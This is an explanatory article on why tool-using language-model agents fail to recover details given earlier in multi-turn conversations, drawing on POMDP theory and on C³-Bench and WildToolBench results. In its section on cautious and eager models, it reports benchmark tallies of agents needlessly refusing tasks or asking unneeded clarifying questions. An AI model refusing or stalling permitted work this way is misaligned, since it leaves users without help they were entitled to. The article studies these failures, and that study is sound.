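# Hidden information in multi-round tasks: why language-model agents fail to recover what was said or shown earlier

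## What hidden information means for an agent that works in rounds

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a weather service or a booking system, and reading what they return. People give these agents work over several messages and seldom repeat themselves, so a later request often lacks something the agent needs. Researchers call the missing detail hidden information when the agent can still recover it by looking back at the conversation, asking, or exploring. Agents fail to recover it so often that tests now exist to measure the problem.

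In a short example conversation, a user tells an agent that they will arrive in New York on 14 March and asks about the weather. The user then asks "How about traffic conditions?", followed by "What are its top recommended attractions?" In a fourth message, the user asks the agent to book a hotel room for one night. *C³-Bench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the weather, traffic and attractions requests in an example that introduces its test of tool-using agents; the date and the hotel request are added here.

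The user's messages would be clear in ordinary conversation, but a traffic service needs a city, and the second message omits it because the first already named it. This type of hidden information is called an omission. The third message mentions the city only as "its", which makes it a reference. The hotel booking needs both a city and a check-in date, and the date is a long-range dependency because the user gave it three turns earlier. For the later benchmark WildToolBench, *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a dependency as long-range only if the information is more than two turns back, so the earliest one can occur is the fourth turn. In C³-Bench, the label is "long-context" and most such cases occur in the third and fourth rounds, so a gap of two turns can count.

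The agent very likely wrote "New York" again when it answered about traffic and attractions, so the city may have last appeared one turn ago, but the date has probably not come up since the first message. A task can be labeled "long-range" because of one parameter even when its other parameters appeared recently.

### The agent loop

A turn, or round, is one user message and everything the agent does in response to it. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of the company's coding agent, describes the loop that runs inside a turn. The model receives a prompt and produces either a final reply or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the agent program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model produces a final reply.

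For the weather question, the model first writes a structured request to the weather service with two named parameters, a location and a date. The service returns a forecast. With the forecast in its prompt, the model then writes a sentence or two for the user.

The software around the model, called the harness, matters as much as the model here. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* gives the formula "agent = model + harness". The model only turns text into text. The harness runs the tools, sets limits on them, and determines what text the model gets. That text normally includes standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the transcript so far. It must all fit in the context window, the maximum amount a model can take in at once. Unless the harness adds separate memory, the model has no other record of the user.

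When the user asks "How about traffic conditions?", the agent has to find the city in the transcript and put it in the location parameter of a new tool call. According to Yu and colleagues in C³-Bench, agents commonly fail here by asking the user to repeat something or by calling the tool with the wrong value. Having to repeat something is annoying for the user, but a wrong value can lead to a room being booked for the wrong night.

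### In the transcript, with the user, or out in the world

Every missing fact in the New York conversation was already in the transcript, but facts can also be hidden elsewhere. If the user never mentioned a date, only the user knows it, and the agent has to ask. If the user wants a hotel near the park with a free room, neither party knows which hotels have one, and the agent has to search the booking system.

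Researchers use different tests for facts in the transcript and facts the user holds. For facts in the transcript, they use written dialogues, as in C³-Bench and WildToolBench. The test's makers prepare a conversation, leave a detail out of a later request, and compare the agent's tool calls with an annotated answer. For facts the user holds, they usually use a simulated user, a second language model that plays the customer and gives details when the agent asks. In WildToolBench, Yu and colleagues argue that simulated users behave too flawlessly, which makes the tasks easier than real ones, and make scores vary from run to run. Written dialogues can also test whether an agent asks for missing details, if the right response to some request is a clarifying question. Experiments with sharded instructions, which split one complete request into pieces and reveal one per turn, involve both kinds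 of fact, since the user holds each piece until it is revealed and it then becomes part of the transcript.

Researchers use simulated worlds to study hidden facts in the environment. *NeSyFS* (Xu and Fekri, 2026) uses three well-known ones: ALFWorld (household chores in a text-only house), WebShop (a mock online store) and ScienceWorld (simple experiments in a text-only laboratory). *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller world, a five-by-five grid where an agent observes only the four adjacent squares and has 24 steps to reach a goal. To succeed, the agent has to combine information about obstacles it has just seen with information about obstacles it saw several steps ago.

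That last requirement blurs the classification, because an obstacle starts out as a fact in the world and becomes a fact in the transcript once the agent has seen it. A date the user supplies on request also becomes a fact in the transcript. An agent that fails late in a simulated world may not have found a fact it needed, or may have found it and then not used it, and the final score does not distinguish these cases.

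An agent also has to work out whether missing information was given earlier or never given, and the current message gives little help. "Book me a room for one night" looks the same whether the user stated the date three turns ago or never stated it. Asking for the date is right if the user never stated it, but a failure if they did.

### Partial observability and belief

The standard mathematics for acting on incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process. It comes from operations research, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, gave artificial intelligence its classic treatment. The process has these parts:

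- a set of states $S$ the world can be in, and a set of actions $A$;
- transition probabilities $T(s,a,s')$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- rewards $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a set of possible observations, with probabilities $O(s',a,o)$ of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

The agent never sees the state itself. It sees observations, and from them it can maintain a belief state $b$, which assigns a probability to every state the world might be in. After each action and observation, a new belief $b'$ replaces the old one:

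$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. Multiplying by $O$ corrects this prediction using what the agent observed, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

Kaelbling and her co-authors illustrate this with a tiger behind one of two doors. The agent receives a reward of 10 for opening the other door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening, which identifies the correct side 85% of the time. The agent starts with no information, so left and right each have probability 0.5. It then listens and hears the tiger on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step leaves these probabilities unchanged. The correction step gives 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 for left and 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 for right. Dividing each by their sum, 0.5, gives probabilities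 of 0.85 and 0.15.

This belief is still too uncertain to act on, because opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, while listening again has a reward of −1. If the agent hears the tiger on the left a second time, the products are 0.7225 and 0.0225, and the new belief is about 0.97 to 0.03. Opening the right-hand door then has an expected reward of about +6.7. If the second sound had come from the right instead, the belief would have returned to 0.5 each. Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best policy over a long run of such games is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If the agent's hearing is right only 65% of the time, the required lead rises to five.

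The prediction step didn't change the belief in that example, but it does when the agent opens a door. The tiger then moves at random, so the belief returns to 0.5 for each door, however sure the agent was. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) corrects an earlier version of its algorithm that skipped this step and so produced wrong beliefs whenever an action could change the state.

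Two features of this framework carry over to conversations. First, it treats actions that gather information the same way as actions that change the world. Asking the user to supply a date may get useful information but tries their patience, so a good agent asks when the answer is worth more than the bother.

The other concerns how many turns ago a fact was stated. If the hidden state is the user's travel plan and the user writes "14 March", an ideal agent assigns nearly all its probability to that date, because a user travelling on another day would be very unlikely to write that. The later messages about traffic and attractions are not evidence about the date, so they don't change the agent's belief. The belief should weaken only if the user says something that conflicts with it, or if there is a real chance that plans have changed in the meantime, and not just because more turns have passed.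 For an ideal agent, then, a plainly stated fact from three turns ago is as good as one from the last message, and any drop in accuracy as turns pass comes from the actual agent.

### A complete transcript and an incomplete one

A correctly computed belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that an agent that has it would gain nothing from knowing more about past actions and observations. Language-model agents usually work from the transcript instead of computing a belief. In principle they lose no information this way, because the belief is calculated from the history of actions and observations, together with the starting belief and the rules of the world. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) explicitly treats the conversation history as the belief state. In WildToolBench, Yu and colleagues similarly define the state at each step as the full dialogue history.

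So if an agent books the wrong night while "14 March" is in its context window, it had the information but failed to use it.

This holds most firmly for facts that somebody stated outright, such as a city name, because an agent can recall them without knowing how the world works. In a simulated world, the history determines the right belief only for an agent that also knows the world's rules. *PABU* (2026), which introduces a method for training models to write their own compact beliefs, points out that agents aren't given those rules in practice. An agent lost in a text-only house may therefore have all its observations in view and still misjudge what they imply.

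Chattopadhayay and Halder offer a structural reason why a model might fail to use information already in its transcript. Two transcripts can justify exactly the same belief but differ in order, length or formatting. Since a model responds to the text, it may act differently on them, which a belief-based agent could not do. Their argument establishes that such inconsistency is possible, but experiments are needed to measure how often it happens and how much damage it does. *PABU* adds, in its formal set-up, the more familiar concern that a growing transcript brings in material irrelevant to the task.

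Some direct evidence shows that information can be present inside a model and still not affect what it does. In the grid world, Luo and colleagues fitted linear readouts to the internal activations of three open models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The readouts recovered the map the agent had observed so far with very high accuracy, and usually the best move given that map. Depending on the model, the agent preferred a worse move in 34% to 58% of the states tested while the readout identified the best one. In fewer than 2%, the agent preferred the best move and the readout missed it. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and extracting a ranking from the activations does not show that the model's own later layers could use it. Still, the result counts against the explanation that the agents had lost track of where the obstacles were.

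When a long conversation outgrows the context window, the harness drops older text or replaces it with a summary, which leaves the transcript incomplete. Xu and Fekri note that agents' histories are often hard to compress without causing problems. If the summary of the first turn reads "user asked about New York weather", the date is lost and the agent can't recover it by reading more carefully, so its only good option is to ask.

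Harnesses also leave out information for speed. In one part of C³-Bench, the agent gets only the user's earlier requests and its own closing replies, without the tool calls and results in between. Yu and colleagues justify this as common practice in deployed systems, and they built the later tasks so that the remaining dialogue contains the needed details. Deployed systems have no such guarantee, so a confirmation number that appeared in a tool's output but not in the agent's reply would be lost. Before concluding that a model forgot a fact, it is worth checking that the fact was in the text the model received.

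### Distance in turns and length in tokens

"Far back" can mean many turns ago or many tokens ago (tokens are the word fragments in which models process text). The two are easy to confuse, but one distance can be large while the other is small. A coding agent may read dozens of files within a single turn, so the user's instruction can be an enormous number of tokens back while still belonging to the current turn. The New York conversation has a three-turn gap between the date and the booking, but if the replies are short, the whole exchange fits on a page.

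The written tool-use tests are of the second sort. The C³-Bench dialogues with hidden information contain two to four tasks. WildToolBench dialogues average 5.27 turns, and its tasks average 1.92 tool-call steps. Current context windows hold hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a few brief exchanges fall far below the limit, although large tool results can add a good deal. The name "long-context" in C³-Bench is unfortunate because it suggests very long documents, while the dependency it describes may reach back only two or three messages.

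C³-Bench includes a way to increase the number of tokens without changing the number of turns. Yu and colleagues run the same dialogues a second time with the correct earlier tool calls and results put back in.

### Who wrote the earlier turns

In both runs, the test's makers have prepared and checked the earlier turns, and only the last task counts towards the score. This supplied history is meant to prevent cascading errors. Suppose an agent misreads the traffic question and reports on Boston. When the hotel request arrives, the transcript contains two cities, and a wrong booking could come from poor recall of the first turn or from a faithful reading of the agent's own mistake in the second. Supplying a correct second turn removes this ambiguity.

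Testing an agent on a supplied history is less realistic. In real use, and in most simulated worlds, the agent works from a history it generated itself, so a wrong city in turn two is still there in turn four. An agent that recovers a date from a clean transcript nine times in ten may do noticeably worse with a transcript it produced itself. How much worse depends on how often it makes mistakes and whether it notices them, and a test with a supplied history can't measure either.

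Supplying the history does not remove every influence of earlier turns, either. In WildToolBench, Yu and colleagues describe how a model that made a tool call in one turn tends to make another in the next, even when it should ask a question or simply answer. This can happen even if the earlier turns contain no mistakes. For example, an agent that has just made three successful lookups may go straight to a fourth, inventing a date that the user never gave.

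## Tests on written dialogues with information left out

Before 2025, few tests of tool use included requests that leave out a fact given earlier in the conversation. In C³-Bench, which Yu and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent released in May 2025, every follow-up task depends on something that came before. They regard the third version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard as the closest predecessor of C³-Bench, and by their count only 15.7% of the leaderboard's tasks relate to an earlier task in the same conversation.

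### How the dialogues came about

The tools come from a public collection of 400 tool lists, with about 1,600 functions in total. A language model made up a plausible result for each tool call in the dialogues, so no real weather service or booking system was involved.

Models from Tencent's own Hunyuan family also drafted the conversations, taking several roles in turn. As the user, a model wrote a request. In other roles, it chose the tools, made up their output, wrote the reply to the user and checked the plan for mistakes.

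Yu and colleagues chose the kind of response each request would call for before generating the conversation. It could be a single tool call, several tool calls, a plain reply without a tool, or a clarifying question followed by a call. Four tasks in a row allow 4⁴ = 256 sequences of these responses, and C³-Bench has 256 four-task dialogues. For each request after the first, they also randomly picked one of the three ways of hiding information (omission, reference or long-range dependency).

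In the published example of an omission, a user asks for the weekend weather in Chicago, doesn't like it, and asks the agent to "check Las Vegas again". The agent has to infer that the user wants the weather there for the same weekend. In the example of a reference, a user sells 20 dragon helms, item number 2513, in the online game RuneScape and then writes "Sell 10 more." The long-range example is a conversation about wheelchair access at Howard Station in Chicago, other accessible stations nearby and the platforms at a terminal. It ends with the request "Check the train schedule there again."

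The labels are imprecise. "Sell 10 more" has no pronoun and could equally be labeled an omission. The "there" in the train example is a reference, and by then the conversation has named so many stations that a human clerk might reasonably ask which one the user means.

Five language-model researchers then corrected the drafts. For each request, they chose the best of several candidates and reworded it to sound more like a person, and they fixed wrong tool calls. By their own count, 62% of the raw material was correct. That rose to 86% after they checked their own work twice, 94% after they checked each other's, and 100% after a senior expert's review. The expert read all the disputed cases but only a 10% sample of the approved ones, so a few flawed items could have survived.

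The finished set has 1,024 items, with 256 each for one, two, three and four tasks. Only the 768 items with more than one task can test hidden information, since a first request has no history to hide anything in.

### What the agent sees and what counts as correct

The hidden-information test is the run that leaves out the earlier tool calls and results, and only its last task counts. In the RuneScape item, the agent therefore can't see the call that used the number 2513, but the number still appears in the user's request and in the reply.

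Scoring is harder when a task requires several tool calls, because more than one order can be correct. Yu and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a slide presentation about popular films. One tool creates the presentation, another fetches the film rankings, a third looks up details of the films, and a fourth makes the slides. Looking up the details requires the rankings, and making the slides requires both the details and the presentation. The agent can create the presentation before, between or after the two film lookups, or at the same time as either one, so there are five valid sequences. People annotated the dependencies, and a program listed every valid sequence.

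The program compares the agent's calls with this list one step at a time. Each correct call rules out some sequences, and the attempt fails if a call matches none of the remaining sequences. A slow but allowed order counts as correct, but an extra lookup counts as an error even if it does no harm.

Of the four kinds of response, a plain reply is the right one for a quarter of the final tasks, so a model that almost never calls a tool still gets about a quarter of the items right. Hammer2.1-1.5B, a very small model trained for tool use, comes close to this. It got 93% of the plain-reply tasks right but less than 4% of each of the other three kinds, for a score of 24.9% on the 768 items. Scores on this test are therefore best compared with a baseline of about 25% rather than zero.

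### Results by type and by number of tasks

The best of the 49 models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Thinking, got 51.56% of the final tasks right. Here are its scores by type of hidden information, with those of three other well-known models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Model | Reference (%) | Omission (%) | Long-range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.3 | 49.2 | 36.3 |
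| o1 | 53.3 | 48.3 | 38.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 54.4 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.4 | 45.4 | 33.5 |

Yu and colleagues report that accuracy, averaged over models, was 11.0% lower on long-range items than on the others, though the scores of the individual models suggest that they mean percentage points. They found a larger drop, 28.7, when a task needed several tools that depended on one another, so distant information was not the biggest difficulty in the test.

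All 19 models whose scores appear in the paper's appendix did worst on long-range items. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though, the gap between long-range items and references is less than a point, which is much too small to be meaningful. The published percentages are consistent with 349 reference items, 240 omissions and 179 long-range items, and with 179 items, a score near 40% has a margin of error of about seven points either way.

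All 19 models were tested on the same 179 long-range items, so their agreement doesn't count as 19 independent confirmations. If those items are hard for some reason unrelated to distance, every model will do badly on them. The averages show that these items are harder, but they don't show why.

Accuracy also fell by an average of 10.1 points with each added task. GPT-4o got 73.8% of the items right with one task, 49.2% with two, 42.6% with three and 38.7% with four. The drop from one task to two was by far the largest, as it was for the other three models in the table. GPT-4o failed on about a quarter of the items even with no history, so any estimate of how much hidden information lowers its accuracy has to start from 73.8%, not 100%.

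Yu and colleagues say scores are low at three and four tasks because most long-range dependencies occur there and a late task may need facts from several earlier ones. Both explanations are plausible, but they mean that the distance to the needed facts, the number of those facts and the length of the conversation all increase together in this test.

Putting the earlier tool calls and results back into the history raised the scores of all 19 models in the appendix. The best score, again from Gemini 2.0 Thinking, rose to 55.34%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained the most of the four models in the table, from 37.6% to 47.0%. One likely reason is that an old tool call lists the value the agent now needs under its parameter name, so the agent can copy it instead of working it out from prose.

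### One failed item

In an item with two tasks, a pilot asks for the current weather at San Francisco International Airport, including reports from other pilots. The supplied reply gives the temperature, wind, visibility and cloud cover. The pilot then writes only "Weather alerts, delay information?"

The annotated answer has two tool calls. One looks up delays and takes an airport code, SFO. The other looks up weather alerts and takes a region, for which the annotators also entered SFO. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 made both calls and passed.

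Gemini 2.5 Pro looked up the delays but not the alerts. Gemini 2.0 Thinking made no call. It asked which region and airport the pilot was interested in, then offered to look up San Francisco if the pilot confirmed it. OpenAI's o1 asked for a region code and suggested the one for the Oakland air traffic control center as an example.

These three failures are quite different but count the same in the final score. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the right airport but did only half the task. Gemini 2.0 Thinking had evidently found the airport in the transcript, since it named it, but still asked. A pilot would find that irritating, though answering would take only a few seconds. The o1 failure is the most debatable, because an airport is not obviously a region and a human assistant might have asked the same thing. The airport was in the message just before, so none of the failures had to do with how far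 back the information was.

Gemini 2.0 Thinking and o1 also did best on the hidden-information test among the 19 models in the appendix, so asking a needless question doesn't necessarily mean a model is weak.

### WildToolBench and its relation to C³-Bench

Yu and colleagues published WildToolBench at ICLR 2026 and tested 57 models on it. It has 256 dialogues of four tasks each, or 1,024 tasks, and uses 618 different tools. As before, they modeled the requests on logs of real users, had language models write drafts and had people fix them.

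Yu and colleagues give a more detailed account of how the drafts were fixed. They found that the drafts spelled out too much. In one, a user asked for today's weather in Beijing and then, in another full sentence, for today's weather in Shanghai. The annotators changed the second request to "How about Shanghai?" So in at least some items, annotators removed information that the draft had included, and they could use the full version as a guide to what the short one should mean.

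WildToolBench can't count as a replication of the long-range result, because it almost certainly isn't independent of C³-Bench. For GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0 Thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others, the scores on the first, second, third and fourth task of a dialogue are identical, to two decimal places, to those from the C³-Bench run with the tool calls put back. The percentages for data quality after each round of checking are identical too. The most likely explanation is that both papers use the same 1,024 tasks. WildToolBench does add newer models and a new way of reporting the scores.

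The overlap also reveals a probable labeling mistake. WildToolBench reports a score of 56.2 on references for ToolACE2-8B, an open model specialized in tool use. C³-Bench reports 56.25 for the same model on omissions and 49.86 on references. One of the papers has probably swapped the two labels, so it is unwise to draw conclusions from differences between reference and omission scores. The long-range scores don't seem to be affected.

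WildToolBench requires a long-range detail to lie more than two turns back. But Yu and colleagues told the model writing the requests to use earlier content "excluding the last round", which allows a gap of two turns. Human editors may have removed such cases later. If they didn't, some of the items called long-range reach back only a little further than an ordinary omission.

### Scores on single tasks and on whole dialogues

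No model got more than 50% of the long-range tasks right, and most scored between 30% and 45%. Among the models that Yu and colleagues plotted, the gap between best and worst was 17.3 points, wider than for the other two task types. Over all 1,024 tasks, Gemini 2.0 Thinking again had the highest task accuracy, at 61.04%.

The number that Yu and colleagues put in their abstract is session accuracy, the share of dialogues in which a model gets all four tasks right. No model reached 15%, and Gemini 2.0 Thinking came closest with 14.45%. It sounds like a collapse over the course of a conversation, but most of it is multiplication. That model got 78.1% of the first tasks right, 63.7% of the second, 52.0% of the third and 50.4% of the fourth. If success on one task had nothing to do with success on another, it would complete this share of the dialogues:

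$$0.781 \times 0.637 \times 0.520 \times 0.504 \approx 0.130$$

The actual figure is slightly higher. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the same calculation gives 5.5%, and the reported session accuracy is 5.86%. To complete half of the dialogues, a model would need to get about 84% of the tasks right at every position. Session accuracy shows how fast errors add up for a user with four things to do, but it provides little evidence about hidden information beyond the scores on single tasks.

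It also doesn't describe a real session. The match with C³-Bench implies that each of the four tasks came with a correct history, whatever the model had done on earlier tasks. In a live conversation, the model's own errors would stay in the transcript, though a user could notice and correct them.

Yu and colleagues also found that accuracy falls as a conversation switches more often between kinds of task, in some cases by as much as 30%. They attribute this partly to models' tendency to repeat what they did last. But a dialogue must reach its fourth task before it can have three switches, so dialogues with many switches also have the longest histories.

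### Cautious models and eager models

For WildToolBench, Yu and colleagues sorted each model's failures into nine categories. Four of them matter most here:

- A needless refusal, where the agent declines to act although it could have.
- A wrong tool. The full label is "Wrong Name / Missing Info", so this category may also include calls that the agent made without a detail it needed.
- A redundant call, which the task didn't require.
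- A wrong parameter value, such as Boston instead of New York.

The table gives the share of each model's own failures that fell into these categories. The remaining failures belong to the other five.

| Model | Needless refusal (%) | Wrong tool (%) | Redundant call (%) | Wrong value (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 24.6 | 8.0 | 23.1 | 12.3 |
| o1 | 30.6 | 8.5 | 21.3 | 11.4 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 21.7 | 14.5 | 13.9 |
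| Grok-4 | 3.7 | 24.1 | 17.8 | 12.1 |
| GPT-5 | 15.9 | 13.1 | 31.7 | 6.5 |

Yu and colleagues call models like Gemini 2.0 Thinking cautious and models like xAI's Grok-4 eager. Out of 1,024 tasks, Gemini 2.0 Thinking needlessly refused 98 and chose a wrong tool in 32, while Grok-4 needlessly refused 19 and chose a wrong tool in 123.

Cautious models do better on this test. In a quarter of the tasks, the right response is a clarifying question, and Gemini 2.0 Thinking got 52.3% of these right while Grok-4 got 33.6%. In another quarter, a plain reply is enough, and Gemini scored 94.9% to Grok-4's 66.0%. On tasks that needed exactly one tool call, Grok-4 scored slightly higher, 59.4% to 56.6%. The specialized model xLAM-2-70B had the highest score of all 57 models on these single-call tasks, 64.5%, but scored only 48.7% overall because it did poorly on tasks that needed a question or a plain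 reply.

So the ranking depends a lot on each kind of response getting a quarter of the tasks. For a service where nearly every request needs a lookup, an eager model might well be the better choice, though it would also make more errors that are hard to undo, such as an unwanted change to a booking.

GPT-5 finished below GPT-4o, with 49.1% of tasks and 5.9% of dialogues correct. Yet Yu and colleagues list it at 96.7% on the telecom part of τ²-Bench, another tool-use test, where GPT-4o got 25.1%. Redundant calls made up nearly a third of GPT-5's failures, or about 165 tasks. Some of those calls were probably wasteful or harmful. Others may have been double-checking that a user would never notice, but the matching procedure counts both as failures. It seems unlikely that GPT-5 was worse than its predecessor at keeping track of a conversation.

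Such a table might indicate how often agents lose track of a fact. If the agent recalled the wrong city, the error would appear as a wrong parameter value, and wrong values make up only 7% to 14% of the failures in the table. Similarly, in C³-Bench, at least three quarters of each model's errors concerned the choice of tool, and only a minority concerned what the model put in the parameters.

But an agent that can't find the city can fail in other ways. It may ask for the city again, as Gemini 2.0 Thinking did with the airport, or choose a different tool that doesn't need a city. WildToolBench then counts the same recall failure as a refusal or a wrong tool. Its categories also cover all 1,024 tasks, including the 256 opening tasks, where nothing is hidden. They are useful for predicting which errors a user will face with a particular model, but much less useful for finding the cause.

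### How old the scores are

WildToolBench came out in 2026 but covers only models from 2025 or earlier. The newest include GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, all from summer 2025. The newest models in C³-Bench are from spring 2025. Neither test appears to have published scores for models released in 2026, so statements such as "no model exceeds 50%" apply to models that the leading companies have since replaced several times.

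The only later scores on C³-Bench seem to come from Tencent itself. In June 2025, Tencent's model page *Hunyuan-A13B-Instruct* reported 63.5 for the new model, 58.8 for o1 and 55.3 for DeepSeek-R1. The o1 and DeepSeek-R1 scores equal those models' overall task accuracy in WildToolBench, so the 63.5 should be compared with the best overall score there, 61.04, and not with the 51.56 from the hidden-information test.

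Some smaller models later did even better. Tencent's *Hunyuan-1.8B-Instruct* lists 54.6 for the 1.8-billion-parameter model in its title, 64.3 for a 4-billion-parameter version and 68.5 for a 7-billion-parameter version. The 7-billion-parameter version, which would fit on a good laptop, scores higher than every model in WildToolBench and beats GPT-5 by more than 19 points.

The 7-billion model is probably not that much better at following conversations in general. On τ-Bench, where the agent serves a simulated customer, Tencent reports a score of 35.3 for it and 60.4 for o1. Tencent made both the test and this family of models, and older members of the family wrote the first drafts of the dialogues. The models may score well because they are familiar with the style of the requests and with the annotators' idea of a correct answer, whether or not Tencent trained them on similar data. Still,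 the result shows that a high score on these tasks doesn't require a large model, and that the low scores of 2025 were well below what models can achieve.

For models from 2026, the nearest evidence comes from other tests. *E-Bench (2026)* covers multi-step tool use in real products, not hidden information specifically. Moonshot's Kimi-K3 ranks first, with an average of 73.79% over three runs, but only 58.82% of the tasks succeeded in all three. C³-Bench and WildToolBench give a single accuracy figure for each model, which can't show this kind of unreliability.

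## How much of the long-range gap is due to distance

Models in C³-Bench scored about 11 points lower on long-range items than on the others. The natural explanation is that agents recall a fact less reliably as it moves further back in the conversation. In WildToolBench, Yu and colleagues similarly suggest that accumulating messages dilute a model's attention to the current task, especially when the task requires recall.

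But long-range items also come later in the dialogue than other items, and they may need more facts. The published percentages are detailed enough to estimate some of the effect of these differences. Unless credited to a source, the calculations below are new and use Yu and colleagues' scores. Both papers almost certainly use the same tasks, so the long-range result rests on a single set of 179 items.

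### The biggest fall comes at the second task

The table gives accuracy on the last task of a dialogue in the run that leaves out earlier tool calls and results. The bottom row averages the 19 models in the C³-Bench appendix.

| Model | One task (%) | Two tasks (%) | Three tasks (%) | Four tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 75.8 | 59.0 | 50.4 | 45.3 |
| o1 | 69.1 | 53.9 | 50.0 | 40.6 |
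| GPT-4o | 73.8 | 49.2 | 42.6 | 38.7 |
| Average of 19 | 59.8 | 43.1 | 36.5 | 32.3 |

In a dialogue with two tasks, the missing detail can hardly be far back, because there is only one earlier task. Yet average accuracy drops 16.6 points from one task to two, which is 61% of the total drop from one task to four. The share is 70% for GPT-4o and 55% for Gemini 2.0 Thinking. Having to look back at all lowers these models' accuracy more than adding the third and fourth tasks does.

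Hidden information doesn't account for all of the 16.6 points, either. Follow-up requests may be harder for other reasons, and in this run the agent can't see what its tools returned earlier.

The scores also contain some noise. A dialogue with one task has no earlier tool calls to leave out, so its prompt should be the same in both C³-Bench runs. The two scores still differ by 1.2 points on average, and by 3.1 for one model. *PROOF-Gen* (2026), which trains small models to use tools, reports similar variation on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, with differences of up to 3.3 points between runs on categories of 60 tasks. Differences of a point or two are therefore too small to interpret.

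### Long-range items against others from the same rounds

GPT-4o got 65 of the 179 long-range items right (36.3%) and 269 of the other 589 (45.7%). The gap is 9.4 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 8 points.

This comparison is unfair to the long-range items. The other 589 include the two-task dialogues, which are easier for every model in the table, while Yu and colleagues say that long-range items occur mainly in the third and fourth rounds. Suppose they all do. GPT-4o got 109 of the 256 three-task items right and 99 of the 256 four-task items. Taking out the long-range items leaves its accuracy on the remaining items from those rounds:

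$$\frac{109+99-65}{512-179}=\frac{143}{333}\approx 42.9\%$$

For GPT-4o, the correction shrinks the gap to 6.6 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points, so the gap could be zero for this model alone. Here is the same correction for other models.

| Model | Gap, all items (points) | Gap, third and fourth rounds only (points) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13.3 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 13.3 | 10.0 |
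| GPT-4o | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Average of 19 | 9.6 | 6.8 |

The number of long-range items makes the assumption plausible. Yu and colleagues chose the way of hiding information at random, so if long-range was one of three equally likely options in the third and fourth rounds and not an option in the second, about 171 items should be long-range. The actual number is 179. If long-range had been an option in all three rounds, the expected number would be about 256. This evidence is only suggestive, because the same reasoning predicts equal numbers of references and omissions, and there are 349 of one and 240 of the other.

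The result is less favorable under a stricter assumption. If long-range means more than two turns back, as WildToolBench defines it, nearly all long-range items would be in the fourth round. The gap would then be 7.8 points for GPT-4o and 13.2 for Gemini 2.0 Thinking, and the correction for Gemini would almost disappear. The papers don't report long-range accuracy by round, which is needed to settle the question.

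If distance causes the entire remaining gap, it still explains only a small part of the models' loss of accuracy on late tasks. Long-range items make up 35% of the third and fourth rounds, so without the gap, average accuracy there would be 36.8% instead of 34.4%. That difference of 2.4 points is roughly a tenth of the 25.4 points the models have lost since the first task. If all the long-range items are in the fourth round, distance would explain a fifth of that round's loss.

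### More facts to recover and more to confuse

Yu and colleagues point out that a late task may need details from several earlier ones. A hotel booking that takes its city from one turn and its date from another is harder than one that needs only the city, even if both details are recent.

If an agent recovers each fact independently with probability $p$, it recovers all $k$ facts with probability $p^k$. An agent that recovers one fact 90% of the time recovers two facts 81% of the time and three facts 73% of the time.

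GPT-4o's scores show how far this can go. Its accuracy on two-task items is two-thirds of its accuracy on single tasks (49.2% against 73.8%). Suppose that this ratio is its chance of recovering one earlier fact. Its expected accuracy is then

$$73.8\% \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k$$

which gives 49.2% for one fact, 32.8% for two and 21.9% for three. In the last two rounds, GPT-4o scored 36.3% on long-range items and 42.9% on the rest, and both figures lie between the predictions for one fact and two. If 79% of the long-range items and 38% of the rest needed two facts, and all the others needed one, this model would reproduce the 6.6-point gap with no effect of distance at all.

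The model is crude, because some tasks call for only a plain reply and may need no exact value from earlier, and because an agent that misreads one detail is probably more likely to misread the next. The difference between 79% and 38% is also large. But neither paper reports how many facts each item needs, so the published scores are not enough to rule the model out.

Scores also depend on the kind of response a task requires. In this run, Gemini 2.0 Thinking got 91.8% of plain-reply tasks right and 28.9% of tasks that needed several tool calls. If the long-range group had contained 16 percentage points fewer plain-reply tasks and 16 more tasks needing several tool calls, Gemini would have scored 10 points lower on it for that reason alone. Random assignment makes such a large imbalance unlikely, unless the human editors introduced it when they chose and rewrote the requests.

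Later rounds also contain more wrong answers to choose from, as in the conversation about accessible train stations. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) tested the effect of these wrong answers when distance plays no part. They gave models a stream of updates that repeatedly replaced the value for each label, then asked for the latest values, which appeared just before the question. Accuracy fell steadily towards zero as the number of replaced values grew, and most of the models' mistakes were old values. Telling the models to ignore the earlier input helped little. The streams are much denser than a chat about travel, so the effect can't be assumed to be as large there. But models may still have more trouble with a travel date that has changed twice than with one given once, long ago.

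### More text without more turns

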